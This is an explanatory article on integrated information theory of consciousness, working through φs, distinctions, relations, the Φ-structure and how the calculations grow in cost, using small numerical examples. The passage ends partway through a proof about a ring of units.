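# Causal relations and the Φ-structure in integrated information theory: how the theory explains what an experience is like

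## What does integrated information theory measure in a physical system?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It aims to explain why some physical systems have experiences while others have none, and why a given experience feels the way it does. IIT measures a system's causal power, meaning how strongly a set of units, such as neurons or transistors, in its current state constrains its own previous and next states. It then measures how much of that constraint disappears when the set is cut into parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2023) sets out the current version.

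Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, illustrate the unity of experience with a white page that has the word HONEYMOON in the middle. Someone looking at the page has a single experience that includes the whole word, rather than one experience of HONEY and another of MOON. The experience also has an arrangement, with the letters inside the word and the word inside the page, surrounded by white. A brain scan can show which areas become active as the person reads, but not why that activity comes with the look of a spread-out page rather than the sound of a violin or no experience at all.

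Tononi and his colleagues start from experience, whereas most research on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for whatever might produce experience. They list properties that they take to hold of every conceivable experience, then ask what a physical system would need to match them. These properties are that an experience exists for whoever has it (intrinsicality), is this specific one (information), is a single whole (integration), contains what it contains and no more (exclusion), and has a structure (composition).

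Composition matters most for the question of what an experience is like. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, illustrate it with a body, a hand and a book. A person can pick out each of them, and can also see that the hand belongs to the body and rests on the book. IIT calls the things a person can pick out distinctions, and the ways they are connected relations. A toothache is as unified and definite as the sight of a page, so unity and definiteness cannot explain how the two experiences differ. Of the properties IIT lists, only their particular structure could explain the difference.

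The list is open to dispute. In 2015 Tononi and Koch left open whether it was valid and complete. Albantakis and colleagues now treat it as complete, arguing that people can conceive of experiences without any of the other candidates, such as space, time or a sense of self. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), a broadly sympathetic assessment from outside Tononi's group, accepts exclusion as a reasonable assumption but notes that it is not obvious from introspection. Exclusion is important to the theory because it is the reason the calculation ends with a single set of units.

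### Units and their transition table

In IIT, "physical" means only observable and manipulable, and a *substrate* is any set of units that is physical in this sense. In most worked examples, each unit is either ON, written with a capital letter, or OFF, written in lower case, so the state aB means that A is OFF and B is ON.

Suppose that A and B each copy the other's last state and get it right nine times in ten. An experimenter sets both units to OFF, lets the pair update once, notes the result, and repeats this many times. Both units will be OFF again in 81 percent of the trials, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Doing the same from every other starting state fills in the *transition probability matrix*:

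| Experimenter sets the pair to | Next state ab | Next state Ab | Next state aB | Next state AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ab | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| aB | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| AB | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

*Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) describes such a matrix as a complete description of how a substrate behaves, and everything else in IIT starts from it. To obtain the matrix, the experimenter has to set the units' states, not just observe them. In a second pair, each unit might copy *itself*, again with 90 percent reliability. Its rows for ab and AB would be the same as those above, so someone who only saw the two units in agreement could not tell the pairs apart. If the experimenter sets A to ON and B to OFF, the units that copy each other usually swap states, while the units that copy themselves usually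 keep theirs.

Nobody can carry out this procedure on a brain, because the matrix for just 30 binary units has more than a billion rows. Researchers instead write down a plausible rule for each unit and derive the matrix from those rules, so the accuracy of their results depends on how well the rules describe the real units.

### What a cut takes away

With the matrix in hand, the next step is to find the cause and the effect that the system has within itself. Say the mutual copiers are in state ab. Averaged over all four starting states, the chance that the next state is ab is 0.25. Given that the pair is in ab now, the chance is 0.81. The present state raises the probability of that effect, and the formula for *intrinsic information* puts a number on the increase:

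intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is the average probability. For the pair this gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.25), or 1.374. The unit is the *ibit*, a bit of information weighted by a probability. Researchers calculate this value for every possible next state and take the state with the highest value as the system's effect. They find the cause in a similar way, using Bayes' rule to work back from the present state. In this symmetrical example the cause is also ab, at 1.374 ibits. These are potential causes and effects, since outside influences may have brought the pair to ab from some other state.

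Multiplying by p lowers the information value of a system whose power spreads over many outcomes. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) calculated this effect using a system of four units that each followed a different rule without error. The system had 4 ibits of cause information and 4 of effect information. When they made one unit noisy, so that it produced the right output only 60 percent of the time, both values fell to 1.95. When they instead gave that unit the same rule as one of its neighbours, two different past states could lead to the same present state, and the cause information fell to 1.5.

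To test whether the units work as one system, researchers apply a *partition*, which divides the units into parts and replaces connections between the parts with random noise. Cutting the connection from A to B makes B's two possible next states equally likely. The probability of ab falls from 0.81 to 0.45, and the loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.45), or 0.687 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 0.25, and the loss is 1.374 ibits.

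*System integrated information*, or φs, is the loss at the system's weakest point, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. A cut through many connections usually causes a larger loss than a cut through few, so Marshall and colleagues find the weakest point by dividing each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever and choosing the lowest quotient. Without this division, the search would tend to cut off single units and miss a narrow bridge between two large clusters. They then use the undivided loss at the weakest point to calculate φs. In the pair, the quotients tie at 0.687, and the rule for ties picks the larger loss, so φs is 1.374 ibits.

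The self-copying pair has the same intrinsic information, 1.374 ibits, but its φs is zero. Noise between A and B changes nothing, because neither unit affects the other. φs is also zero when influence runs in only one direction. If B copies A and A copies only itself, a partition that cuts any influence of B on A changes nothing. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) made the same point in *Qualia* with an idealised camera chip of a million light sensors. The chip as a whole can be in an enormous number of states, but cutting it into single sensors would not affect the picture.

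Both units in the example are OFF, but φs is still well above zero because it depends on what would follow from each state the units could be in. Tononi and Koch conclude that silent neurons in the brain can contribute to an experience as long as they are able to fire. Neurons that a drug has disabled contribute nothing, even though their activity looks the same.

Integrated information theory uses the weakest cut because of a principle that Albantakis and colleagues state as "nothing exists more than the least it exists". This principle is philosophical, and no experiment on the units could confirm it. Using the average cut instead would give a different number from the same matrix.

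### How one set of units wins

Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain could have a φs above zero. According to IIT, among sets that overlap, only the one with the highest φs can be a substrate of consciousness. The theory calls this set a *complex*. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the comparison with three noisy units in state aBC. Unit a alone has a φs of 0.04 ibits, all three units together have 0.13, and the pair aB has 0.17, so the pair is the complex. Unit C becomes a background condition. Its state is held fixed in the calculation and it isn't part of the experience, much as a beating heart keeps a person conscious without being part of what the person sees.

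The three-unit system has the second-highest φs, only 0.04 ibits below the highest, but the theory assigns it no consciousness at all. After finding the system with the highest φs, researchers set its units aside and search the rest for the next complex, repeating this until no units remain. In principle they must also repeat the search at every scale, treating molecules, neurons or groups of neurons as the units and trying intervals from microseconds upwards, because a different choice might give a higher φs. Tononi and Boly expect the main complex in the human brain to lie mostly in the back and centre of the cerebral cortex, where dense, lattice-like connections leave few weak points.

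### Why φs and Φ are different numbers

φs identifies the complex and tells a reader almost nothing about what its experience is like. For that, researchers go back to the complex and examine its subsets of units one by one. A subset that has its own irreducible cause and effect within the complex contributes a distinction, whose strength is φd. Where causes or effects fall on the same units in the same state, there is a relation, whose strength is φr. All the distinctions and relations together form the *cause-effect structure*, or *Φ-structure*, which IIT takes to be identical to the experience. Φ, or "big phi", is the sum of every φd and every φr in it, and IIT takes this sum as the quantity of consciousness.

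In the copying pair, unit a has a cause and an effect over B, and unit b has a cause and an effect over A, which makes two distinctions of 0.763 ibits each. The cause and effect of unit a both fall on B being OFF, and this overlap counts as a relation of another 0.763 ibits. The same goes for unit b. The two units taken together add nothing further, because each half of their joint effect comes from one unit alone. Φ is therefore 4 × 0.763, or about 3.05 ibits, while φs is 1.374. Φ is the sum of the components' values, each found by partitioning that component separately rather than the whole structure. A system with many overlapping components can thus have a very large Φ even if its weakest point gives it a modest φs.

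Φ has a different meaning in older papers. In the version of the theory that Tononi and Koch describe, Φ measured how much the whole structure changed under the weakest cut, and the set of elements with the highest Φ was the complex. In IIT 4.0, φs is used to identify the complex, and Φ is the sum of the φ values of the structure's distinctions and relations. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and they argue that its definition is not yet precise enough to allow it.

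### From shapes to relations

IIT has always treated the quality of an experience as a kind of structure, but its account of that structure has changed several times. Tononi's 2004 paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposed a "qualia space" whose dimensions were the elements of a complex. In 2009, Balduzzi and Tononi instead gave the space one axis for each possible *state* of the system, which makes 16 axes for four binary units. Each group of connections fixed a point in the space, and arrows between the points enclosed a shape. Balduzzi and Tononi identified this shape with the quality of the experience and its height with Φ. IIT 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published in 2014, replaced the shape with a constellation of "concepts", the forerunners of today's distinctions. Each concept was represented as a star whose position showed what a group of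 units implied about the system's past and future, and whose size showed how irreducible the concept was. The theory had no separate account of what bound concepts to one another until 2019, when Haun and Tononi first described relations in a paper on why space feels extended. IIT 4.0 revised the definition of relations in 2023 and included their strengths in Φ.

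## How do overlapping causes and effects form one structure?

Once researchers have found the complex, they examine every group of units inside it. A complex of three units has seven groups: three single units, three pairs and the full set. Each group may have a cause and an effect, and these may fall on the same units as the causes and effects of other groups. Albantakis and colleagues argue that this structure would not appear in a list of what each unit does alone or in a table of how the whole system moves from one state to the next.

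### From a group of units to a distinction

In IIT, a *mechanism* is a group of units in its current state. Its *purview* is the set of units over which it specifies a cause or an effect. A mechanism has a cause purview and an effect purview, which can consist of different units. For instance, a neuron's cause purview could be one neighbour, and its effect purview three others.

Researchers first have to separate what the mechanism does from what the rest of the complex does. They therefore replace the other units of the complex with random noise, drawn separately for each connection. Suppose unit A affects B, while another unit, X, sends signals to both B and C. If B and C received the same random signal from X, they would tend to change together, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of A on both.

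Researchers then look for the purview state about which the mechanism is most informative. They use the same formula as for a whole system, p × log₂(p / q). In the pair of units that copy each other with 90 percent reliability, unit a is OFF, which gives B a 90 percent chance of being OFF next, compared with 50 percent on average. The intrinsic information of that effect is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.763 ibits. The chance of B being ON drops below its average, so that state gets a negative value. The effect of unit a on B is therefore that B is OFF. A similar calculation using Bayes' rule finds the cause.

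The next step is to test whether the mechanism produces this effect as one thing. Researchers cut connections between the mechanism and its purview, replace them with noise, and see how far the probability of the effect state falls:

φe = p × log₂(p / probability after the weakest cut)

If any cut leaves the probability unchanged or raises it, the effect is reducible and its value is zero. Researchers choose the weakest cut by the same rule they use for a whole system. The cause has its own value, φc, calculated in the same way.

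*Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) allows a cut only if it breaks the mechanism into at least two parts or separates the whole mechanism from its whole purview. It rules out cuts that keep the mechanism in one piece and remove only some of its targets. If unit A affects A, B and C, cutting only the connection to C would measure A's power over C and ignore its power over A and B. A single unit has no parts to separate, so the only cut allowed for it removes all of its influence.

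A pair of units can pass the test even when neither unit has an effect alone. Suppose that C has a 90 percent chance of turning ON when exactly one of A and B is ON, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. At present A is ON and B is OFF, so the chance is 90 percent. Replacing A, B or both with noise lowers it to 50 percent, so neither unit has an effect on C by itself. Every permissible cut therefore removes 0.763 ibits, which makes the pair's effect on C irreducible.

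A mechanism has many candidate purviews, so researchers repeat the search for each one and keep the one with the highest value. In the copying pair, unit a has three candidates for its effect. The value is highest over B alone, at 0.763 ibits, so B is the effect purview. The value over A is zero because A does not influence itself. Over both units, the state ab has a probability of 0.45, which falls to 0.25 after the cut, giving a value of 0.382 ibits. Including A halves the result because unit a leaves A as likely to be ON as OFF.

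The cause and the effect often differ in strength, and φd is the smaller of the two values. Haun and Tononi's *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019) gives an example from a row of eight units, A to H, that are all OFF. The pair CD has both its strongest effect (0.081) and its strongest cause (0.052) over C and D themselves, so its φd is 0.052. IIT 4.0 has since changed some details of the measure but still takes the smaller value. A mechanism with a strong effect but no irreducible cause has a φd of zero and contributes nothing. A mechanism with a φd above zero forms a candidate *distinction*, which consists of the mechanism, its cause, its effect and its φd.

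Symmetrical systems often produce ties. If two states of one purview tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the state that agrees with what the whole system specifies. If two purviews tie, they choose the one that gives the finished structure the highest Φ, which is usually the larger purview because it allows more relations. One of the ingredients of Φ can therefore depend on Φ itself. Barbosa and colleagues expect such ties to be very rare in physical systems, which have some noise and connections that vary in strength.

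To belong to the structure, a distinction must also be *congruent* with the one cause state and one effect state that the complex as a whole specifies, meaning that it specifies the same units in the same states. Suppose that A excites B while C and D inhibit B more strongly, and that A, C and D are all ON. The system as a whole then specifies that B will be OFF, but A alone, with noise in place of C and D, specifies that B will be ON. Researchers therefore discard A's distinction, however irreducible it is. Albantakis and colleagues base this rule on the property they call information, which means that an experience is this specific one. They argue that a component specifying a conflicting state therefore cannot be part of it.

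### How distinctions form relations

Two distinctions are related if they both specify at least one unit in the same state, whether in the cause, the effect or both. A relation can join any number of distinctions, as long as all of them have at least one such unit in common, and the number it joins is its *degree*. If three distinctions all specify that B is ON, they form three relations of degree two and one of degree three. A single distinction can also have a *self-relation*, of degree one, when its cause and effect overlap.

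Distinctions can overlap in several ways at once, and each way is a *face* of the relation. Two distinctions' causes might overlap, or the effect of one might overlap with the cause of the other. Researchers find the faces by selecting the cause, the effect or both from each distinction and checking whether all the selected causes and effects share a unit in the same state. With three options per distinction, a relation between two distinctions has up to 3 × 3 = 9 faces, and a relation among three has up to 27. A self-relation has only one. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) describes a relation as a bundle of faces. Each face also has a degree, which is the number of causes and effects that overlap in it.

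The *joint purview* is the union of the units in all the faces. If two distinctions both have their cause over A and their effect over B, with all states in agreement, their causes overlap over A and their effects overlap over B. The joint purview is then AB, even though no single face covers both units. Albantakis and colleagues prove that, for relations of degree two and above, the joint purview contains exactly those units that appear, in the same state, in the cause or effect of every distinction in the relation, so researchers can find it without listing the faces.

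The strength of a relation is

φr = (number of units in the joint purview) × (smallest φd per purview unit among the distinctions)

A distinction's φd per purview unit is its φd divided by the number of units in its cause and effect. A unit that appears in both counts once if it has the same state in each, and twice if its states are opposite.

Φ is the sum of every φd and every φr, and *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) still defines it this way. The number of possible relations rises extremely fast as a complex grows, but two distinctions can show every part of the calculation.

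### An example with two distinctions

Suppose a complex has four units, A to D, and exactly two distinctions. Every unit is ON in every cause and effect. Distinction 1 has a φd of 0.4, and its cause and effect are both over AB. Distinction 2 has a φd of 0.9, a cause over BC and an effect over BCD.

Distinction 1 covers two different units (A and B), so its φd per unit is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Distinction 2 covers three (B, C and D), so its φd per unit is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

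The cause and effect of Distinction 1 overlap completely, over A and B. Its self-relation has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, equal to its φd. The cause and effect of Distinction 2 overlap over B and C, but D appears only in the effect. Its self-relation therefore has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, two thirds of its φd.

The relation between the two distinctions has nine faces, each combining some of their two causes and two effects. Four faces include one from each distinction: cause with cause, cause with effect, effect with cause, and effect with effect. Another four include both from one distinction and one from the other. The ninth includes all four. B is the only unit AB shares with BC or with BCD, so all nine faces exist and each covers only B. The joint purview has one unit and the smaller φd per unit is 0.2, so φr is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

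| Component | Units in the overlap | Calculation | Strength (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction 1 | | given | 0.4 |
| Distinction 2 | | given | 0.9 |
| Self-relation of Distinction 1 | A, B | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Self-relation of Distinction 2 | B, C | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Relation between Distinctions 1 and 2 | B | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Φ | | sum | 2.5 |

The nine faces do not add nine terms to Φ. They describe how the distinctions overlap, and the relation counts once.

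The total can also be divided among the distinctions. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, compare a Φ-structure to a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of points. The points are the distinctions and the links are the relations. They call a distinction together with all its relations a distinction Φ-fold. To avoid counting a relation twice, they divide its strength equally among the distinctions it joins. Distinction 1 then accounts for 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 ibits and Distinction 2 for 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6 ibits, which add up to the same total of 2.5 ibits.

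A Φ-fold can also contain many distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues think that anything a person can pick out in an experience, such as a book or a spot on a wall, corresponds to a Φ-fold of this kind. They reason that attention acts on groups of neurons, so it highlights every distinction and relation that depends on those neurons. Introspection would then be too coarse to find a single distinction like the ones in the example.

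A Φ-structure can also consist of unconnected parts. The two distinctions of the copying pair each have a self-relation, but they share no unit, so no relation connects them. The pair still counts as one complex because its φs is above zero. The theory thus explains the unity of an experience by the irreducibility of the system, and uses relations to explain how the contents of the experience fit together.

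### When two distinctions disagree about a unit

Now suppose that Distinction 2 specifies B as OFF in both its cause and its effect, while Distinction 1 still specifies it as ON. Both distinctions include B, but because they give it different states, all nine faces disappear, the joint purview is empty and the relation no longer exists. The other four components add up to 2.3.

In a full calculation, the difference would be larger, because at least one of the distinctions would fail the congruence test. The whole system specifies one state for B on the cause side and one on the effect side. If B is ON on both sides, researchers discard Distinction 2, and Φ is 0.8. If B is OFF on both sides, they discard Distinction 1, and Φ is 1.5. If B is ON on one side and OFF on the other, neither distinction is congruent, so they discard both.

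Two distinctions that specify different states for a unit can both belong to a Φ-structure only if one has the unit in its cause and the other has it in its effect. For example, if the system specifies that B was ON and will be OFF, one distinction could have B ON in its cause and another could have B OFF in its effect. The two distinctions would form no relation over B. A single distinction's cause and effect can also differ in this way. If Distinction 1 had AB as its cause and Ab as its effect, B would count twice, once for each state, and the distinction's φd per unit would fall from 0.2 to 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Its self-relation would cover only A, with a strength of 0.13 instead of 0.4.

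### Why a larger mechanism cannot replace a relation

The theory already tests larger groups of units for distinctions of their own, but it also needs relations, because combining two mechanisms does not always give a new mechanism that could represent the overlap between their distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a complex of two units in state aB, where unit a has a distinction and the pair aB has another. B is currently ON, but the causes and effects of both distinctions specify it as OFF, so the distinctions form a relation over B with all nine faces. Combining the mechanisms a and aB gives aB, which already has one of the two distinctions, so no larger mechanism is left to represent the overlap.

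Even where a larger mechanism exists, it does not replace a relation. A distinction of the units A, B and C together depends on what those units do jointly, and researchers test it by separating the units. A relation depends on whether two existing distinctions specify the same thing, so researchers test it by separating the distinctions instead. The combined mechanism might be reducible, or its cause and effect might be over quite different units. If it did specify the shared unit, it would be a third distinction that overlaps with the first two, and the theory would still need relations to describe those overlaps.

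Relations also determine which units in different distinctions are the same. In a diagram, the labels show that the B in AB is also the B in BC, but IIT aims to describe the system from within, where there are no labels. If Distinctions 1 and 2 had no relation, the structure would contain one distinction over two units and another over three, and nothing would indicate that they shared a unit.

### How pairs of units give an order

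Albantakis and colleagues use a row of three units, a, b and c, all specified as OFF, to show what each kind of distinction adds. For simplicity, they consider only effects.

In the simplest case, the system has one distinction, with an effect over all three units together. An outside observer could examine each unit separately, but no mechanism in the system specifies the state of a single unit, so the single units do not exist from the system's own perspective. There are also no relations, because the effect has no other effect to overlap with. If the system instead has one effect over a, one over b and one over c, the units are distinct within the system, but nothing binds them together. These effects do not overlap, so there are still no relations.

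When the system has the three single effects and the triple effect, there are three relations: a with abc, b with abc, and c with abc. The units are now distinct and also belong to a common whole. They have no order, however, because swapping any two of them would leave the pattern of relations the same.

Adding effects over the pairs ab and bc raises the number of relations from 3 to 17. Ten of them join two effects, six join three, and one joins four. Because unit b belongs to both pairs, the effect over b alone takes part in seven relations, while the effects over a and c take part in three each. The overlaps therefore place b in the middle without labels or coordinates.

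The order also depends on the absence of an effect over ac. If the system had one, every unit would belong to two pairs, and b would no longer stand out. Swapping a and c leaves all 17 relations in place, so the structure determines that b lies between a and c, but not which end comes first. Haun and Tononi build on this kind of pattern in their account of space.

### Why φr has this formula

The formula for φr reflects the choices to spread each distinction's φd evenly over its purview units and to use the smallest φd per unit among the distinctions in the relation.

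Albantakis and colleagues present the even spread as an assumption that follows from what a distinction is. Researchers look for relations only after showing that each distinction is irreducible. The theory treats a distinction as a component with no internal structure, so it gives every unit in the purview an equal share. Distinctions form a relation by specifying units in common, so the amount lost when the relation breaks should be proportional to the number of those units.

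The even spread hides some differences in causal power. Suppose that unit A makes it 99 percent likely that B will turn ON and 70 percent likely that C will, when each would otherwise have a 50 percent chance. The effect is 0.98 ibits over B alone and 1.02 over B and C together, so the purview is BC. About two thirds of the information in this effect is about B. If the cause is at least as strong and covers the same units in the same states, φd is 1.02, and B and C each get 0.51. An overlap over C then counts as much as an overlap over B, although A has much less influence on C.

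IIT uses the smallest value because of its principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists, which it also uses to find the weakest cut of a system. Removing any one distinction breaks a relation, so Albantakis and colleagues measure the relation by the removal that loses the least. In the example with two distinctions, raising the φd of Distinction 2 from 0.9 to 9 would leave the relation's strength at 0.2, because Distinction 1 would still have only 0.2 per unit. A distinction with a high φd can also have the smallest value per unit if its purview is large. If the 0.9 of Distinction 2 were spread over nine units instead of three, its value per unit and the relation's strength would both fall to 0.1.

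As a result, φr can never be larger than the φd of the weakest distinction in the relation. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) includes this limit among its bounds on the theory's quantities. A relation of degree two or more reaches the limit when every distinction in it covers the same units in the same states. Under the formula, leaving out a shared unit could only lower φr, so the full overlap always has the highest value. This means researchers don't have to search for the best overlap, as they do for the best purview.

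These arguments rest on the theory's own principles, and a different rule for dividing φd would give different values of φr and Φ. The pattern of relations depends less on the rule, because every distinction has a φd above zero, and so two distinctions have a relation whenever they specify a unit in the same state. In the row of three units, b would still lie between a and c under a different rule.

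### What changed between 2019 and 2023

Haun and Tononi's 2019 definition treated a relation much like a cause or an effect, and required a new search for each relation. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* illustrates the definition with two mechanisms in the row of eight units. The effect of BCD is over B, C and D, and the effect of CDE is over C, D and E, with every unit OFF. These effects could overlap over C, D, or both. For each possible overlap, Haun and Tononi cut connections between the mechanisms and the shared units, recalculated the probabilities with noise in place of those connections, and looked for the weakest cut. For the overlap over C and D, the weakest cut separated D from BCD and C from CDE. Haun and Tononi then added the losses for the two effects and kept the overlap with the highest total, which was C and D.

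In the 2019 version of the theory, relations were also counted differently, with every combination of causes and effects that overlapped treated as a separate relation. The example with Distinctions 1 and 2 would have had up to 11 relations, nine between the distinctions and two self-relations. In IIT 4.0, the example has three relations, and the 11 combinations are their faces.

Albantakis and colleagues also changed the definition of a relation's strength, φr. They no longer recalculate any probabilities for a relation. They argue that a distinction is irreducible, so it should contribute the φd it already has, in proportion to how much of its purview lies in the overlap. The strength is now the smallest of these contributions instead of a sum of losses, one for each cause or effect in the relation. Adding a third distinction to a relation between two can therefore lower φr or leave it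 unchanged, but cannot raise it.

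## How fast do these structures grow, and which can be computed?

The example with two distinctions was short because it gave both distinctions in advance. In a full calculation, researchers have to find the distinctions first and then account for every way they overlap. Both tasks grow so quickly with the number of units that the full calculation is feasible only for very small systems.

Any group of units in a complex can be a mechanism. Each unit is either in the group or not, so *n* units form 2^n − 1 non-empty groups, and the complex has at most that many distinctions. Any group of distinctions might share a unit, and a single distinction might have a self-relation, so *d* distinctions form at most 2^d − 1 relations. A complex of *n* units therefore has at most 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations.

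| Units | Most possible distinctions | Most possible relations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9.0 × 10^307 |

Adding one unit roughly doubles the number of possible distinctions. It roughly squares and then doubles the number of possible relations, which rises from 127 for three units to 32,767 for four. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

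Real systems stay below these maxima because many mechanisms are reducible or fail the congruence test, and many distinctions have no unit in common. The size of the gap depends on the wiring, and two networks of six units can differ in Φ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Where the computing time goes

Finding the complex is the first demanding computation. Ten units form 1,023 candidate systems, each with its own weakest cut. All ten units can be divided into two or more groups in 115,974 ways, and the total across all candidates is 677,546. The number of cuts is higher because a cut can also block influence in only one direction. Searching at other scales multiplies the work.

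If all ten units form the complex, the next step is to search for its distinctions. Each of the 1,023 mechanisms has 1,023 candidate cause purviews and 1,023 candidate effect purviews, which makes about 2.1 million combinations to test. Each combination has its own partitions, and their number grows faster than exponentially with the size of the mechanism.

Mayner's doctoral thesis, *Integrated Information Theory* (2023), calculates how long such nested searches take in IIT 3.0. The time needed to find the main complex in a system of n units grows in proportion to n × 103^n, so each extra unit multiplies the work by more than 100. Hanson and Walker had arrived at 13^n, but they counted each comparison of two probability distributions as one step, even though the distributions get longer as the system grows. Neither figure applies to IIT 4.0, which uses different calculations.

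Software can avoid some of this work without losing accuracy. PyPhi, the free software that most researchers use for these calculations, stores intermediate results for reuse. It also skips the search for the weakest cut when some units cannot influence the others even indirectly, because the system's integrated information is then zero.

### Adding up relations without listing them

Listing every relation would take more computation than any other step, but Φ requires only the sum of their strengths. Mayner derives a shortcut for this sum. Each shared unit adds the same amount to a relation's strength, which is the smallest φd per purview unit among the relation's distinctions. Researchers can therefore add up these contributions unit by unit instead of relation by relation.

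Take one unit in one state, and suppose that *k* distinctions include it in their cause or effect. Any two or more of them form a relation. Researchers sort the distinctions by φd per purview unit, from the smallest value, x1, to the largest, xk. The first distinction has the smallest value in every relation it belongs to. It can join any non-empty group of the others, so x1 counts 2^(k−1) − 1 times. The second distinction has the smallest value in every relation that includes it but not the first, so x2 counts 2^(k−2) − 1 times. Continuing in this way gives the total for the unit:

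total for one unit in one state = sum of (2^(k−i) − 1) × xi, for i from 1 to k

Researchers add these totals for all units and states, then add the self-relations, which they can calculate one at a time because there is at most one per distinction.

The earlier example provides a check. Distinction 1 covered A and B, with 0.2 ibits per unit, and Distinction 2 covered B, C and D, with 0.3 ibits per unit. Only one distinction covers each of A, C and D, so their totals are zero, because 2^0 − 1 = 0. Two distinctions cover B, so its total is (2^1 − 1) × 0.2 + (2^0 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.2. Adding the self-relations of 0.4 and 0.6 brings the sum of φr to 1.2. With the two φd values, 0.4 and 0.9, Φ is 2.5 ibits, as before.

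If a third distinction covered only B, with 0.5 ibits per unit, the total for B would be 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.9. Adding up the four relations one by one gives the same total: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for the pairs, and 0.2 for all three together. The shortcut saves little work here, but if 100 distinctions covered B, they would form more than 10^30 relations, and the shortcut would still need only 100 terms.

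The shortcut gives the value of Φ but does not describe the structure. Suppose a system has four distinctions, each with a φd of 0.4 and with its cause and effect over the same two units. The distinctions could cover AB, BC, CD and DE, or they could cover AB, BC, CA and DE. Either way, there are three relations of 0.2 ibits besides the self-relations, and Φ is 3.8 ibits. But the first structure is a chain, while the second is a loop of three distinctions with the fourth on its own. If both were Φ-structures, IIT would treat them as different experiences of equal quantity.

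Researchers can work out any particular relation from the list of distinctions, since it shows which units the distinctions share. But a large system has too many relations for anyone to go through them all and see what pattern they form. So to explain the quality of an experience, researchers have to rely on small systems, or on regular ones where the same pattern repeats from place to place.

### How large the numbers could get

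Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that in any system of binary units, cutting a single connection removes at most 1 ibit of information. The noise that replaces the connection still matches the real input half the time, so the probability of the effect cannot fall below half its previous value. A mechanism's integrated information over a purview therefore cannot exceed the number of possible connections between them. For a mechanism of three units and a purview of four, the limit is 12 ibits.

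The same reasoning limits φs to n(n − 1), or 90 ibits for ten units. The sum of φd over all distinctions is at most (n²/2) × 2^n, or 51,200 ibits for ten units. The limit for relations grows as n² × 2^(2^n). When a large system has an enormous Φ, almost all of it must therefore come from relations.

No system of more than one unit can have all its mechanisms at their maximum. Suppose that A and C are both ON, and that B turns ON only when both are. B is then certain to turn ON. If noise replaced both inputs, the chance would be 25 percent, so the effect of the pair AC on B reaches its maximum of 2 ibits. A alone gives B only a 50 percent chance of turning ON, and its effect is 0.5 ibits out of a possible 1. If A could determine B by itself, it would reach 1 ibit, but C would then add nothing and the pair's effect on B would be reducible. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved in general that once a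 mechanism reaches its maximum over a purview, no mechanism inside it or containing it can reach its maximum over a purview that shares any of the same units.

Mechanisms of the same size also limit one another when they share units. In one family of systems, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi made every mechanism of a chosen size determine its own next state with certainty. With 12 units, the total effect information was highest for mechanisms of seven units. There are fewer groups of seven (792) than of six (924), but each group of seven could be stronger.

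The sum of φr depends more on the size of the purviews than on the φd of the distinctions, because large purviews overlap more often. In one comparison of theoretical limits, the case with the lower sum of φd therefore had the higher sum of φr. The sum of φr is also highest when distinctions with equally large purviews have equal φd. Random wiring rarely has this regularity, and the researchers suggest densely connected grids as the best candidates for a high Φ. Their analysis does not require the system to be a complex, so it leaves open whether a set of units that IIT would count as conscious could reach such values.

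### A ring with a provably large Φ

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) gave the first proof that Φ grows at all in a family of complexes. The proof uses a ring of N binary units. Each unit reads itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, and turns ON if an odd number of the three are ON, a rule called exclusive-or.

The proof covers rings of N units, where N is at least eight and not divisible by three. The second condition ensures that every state has exactly one possible predecessor. In a ring of nine units, which fails this condition, the repeating pattern ON, ON, OFF puts two ON units in every group of three neighbours, so all nine units turn OFF. Nine units that are all OFF also stay OFF, so the all-OFF state has more than one possible predecessor.

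Mayeux first proved that the whole ring is a complex in every state. If noise replaces the signal from either neighbour, a unit becomes equally likely to turn ON or OFF, a loss of 1 ibit. The loss in ibits from any cut of the ring therefore equals the number of units that lose an input. The weakest cut of the whole ring affects at least four units, so φs is at least 4. Removing a unit opens the ring, and a cut can then split the remaining units in two while affecting only one of them, so every smaller set has a φs below 4.

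The second theorem is about the state in which all units are ON. Every arc of three or more neighbouring units has a distinction, and at least N²/8 of these arcs run through any given unit. Their distinctions all specify that this unit is ON, so any two or more of them form a relation. Combining the number of relations with a minimum strength gives

Φ ≥ 2^(N²/8) × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

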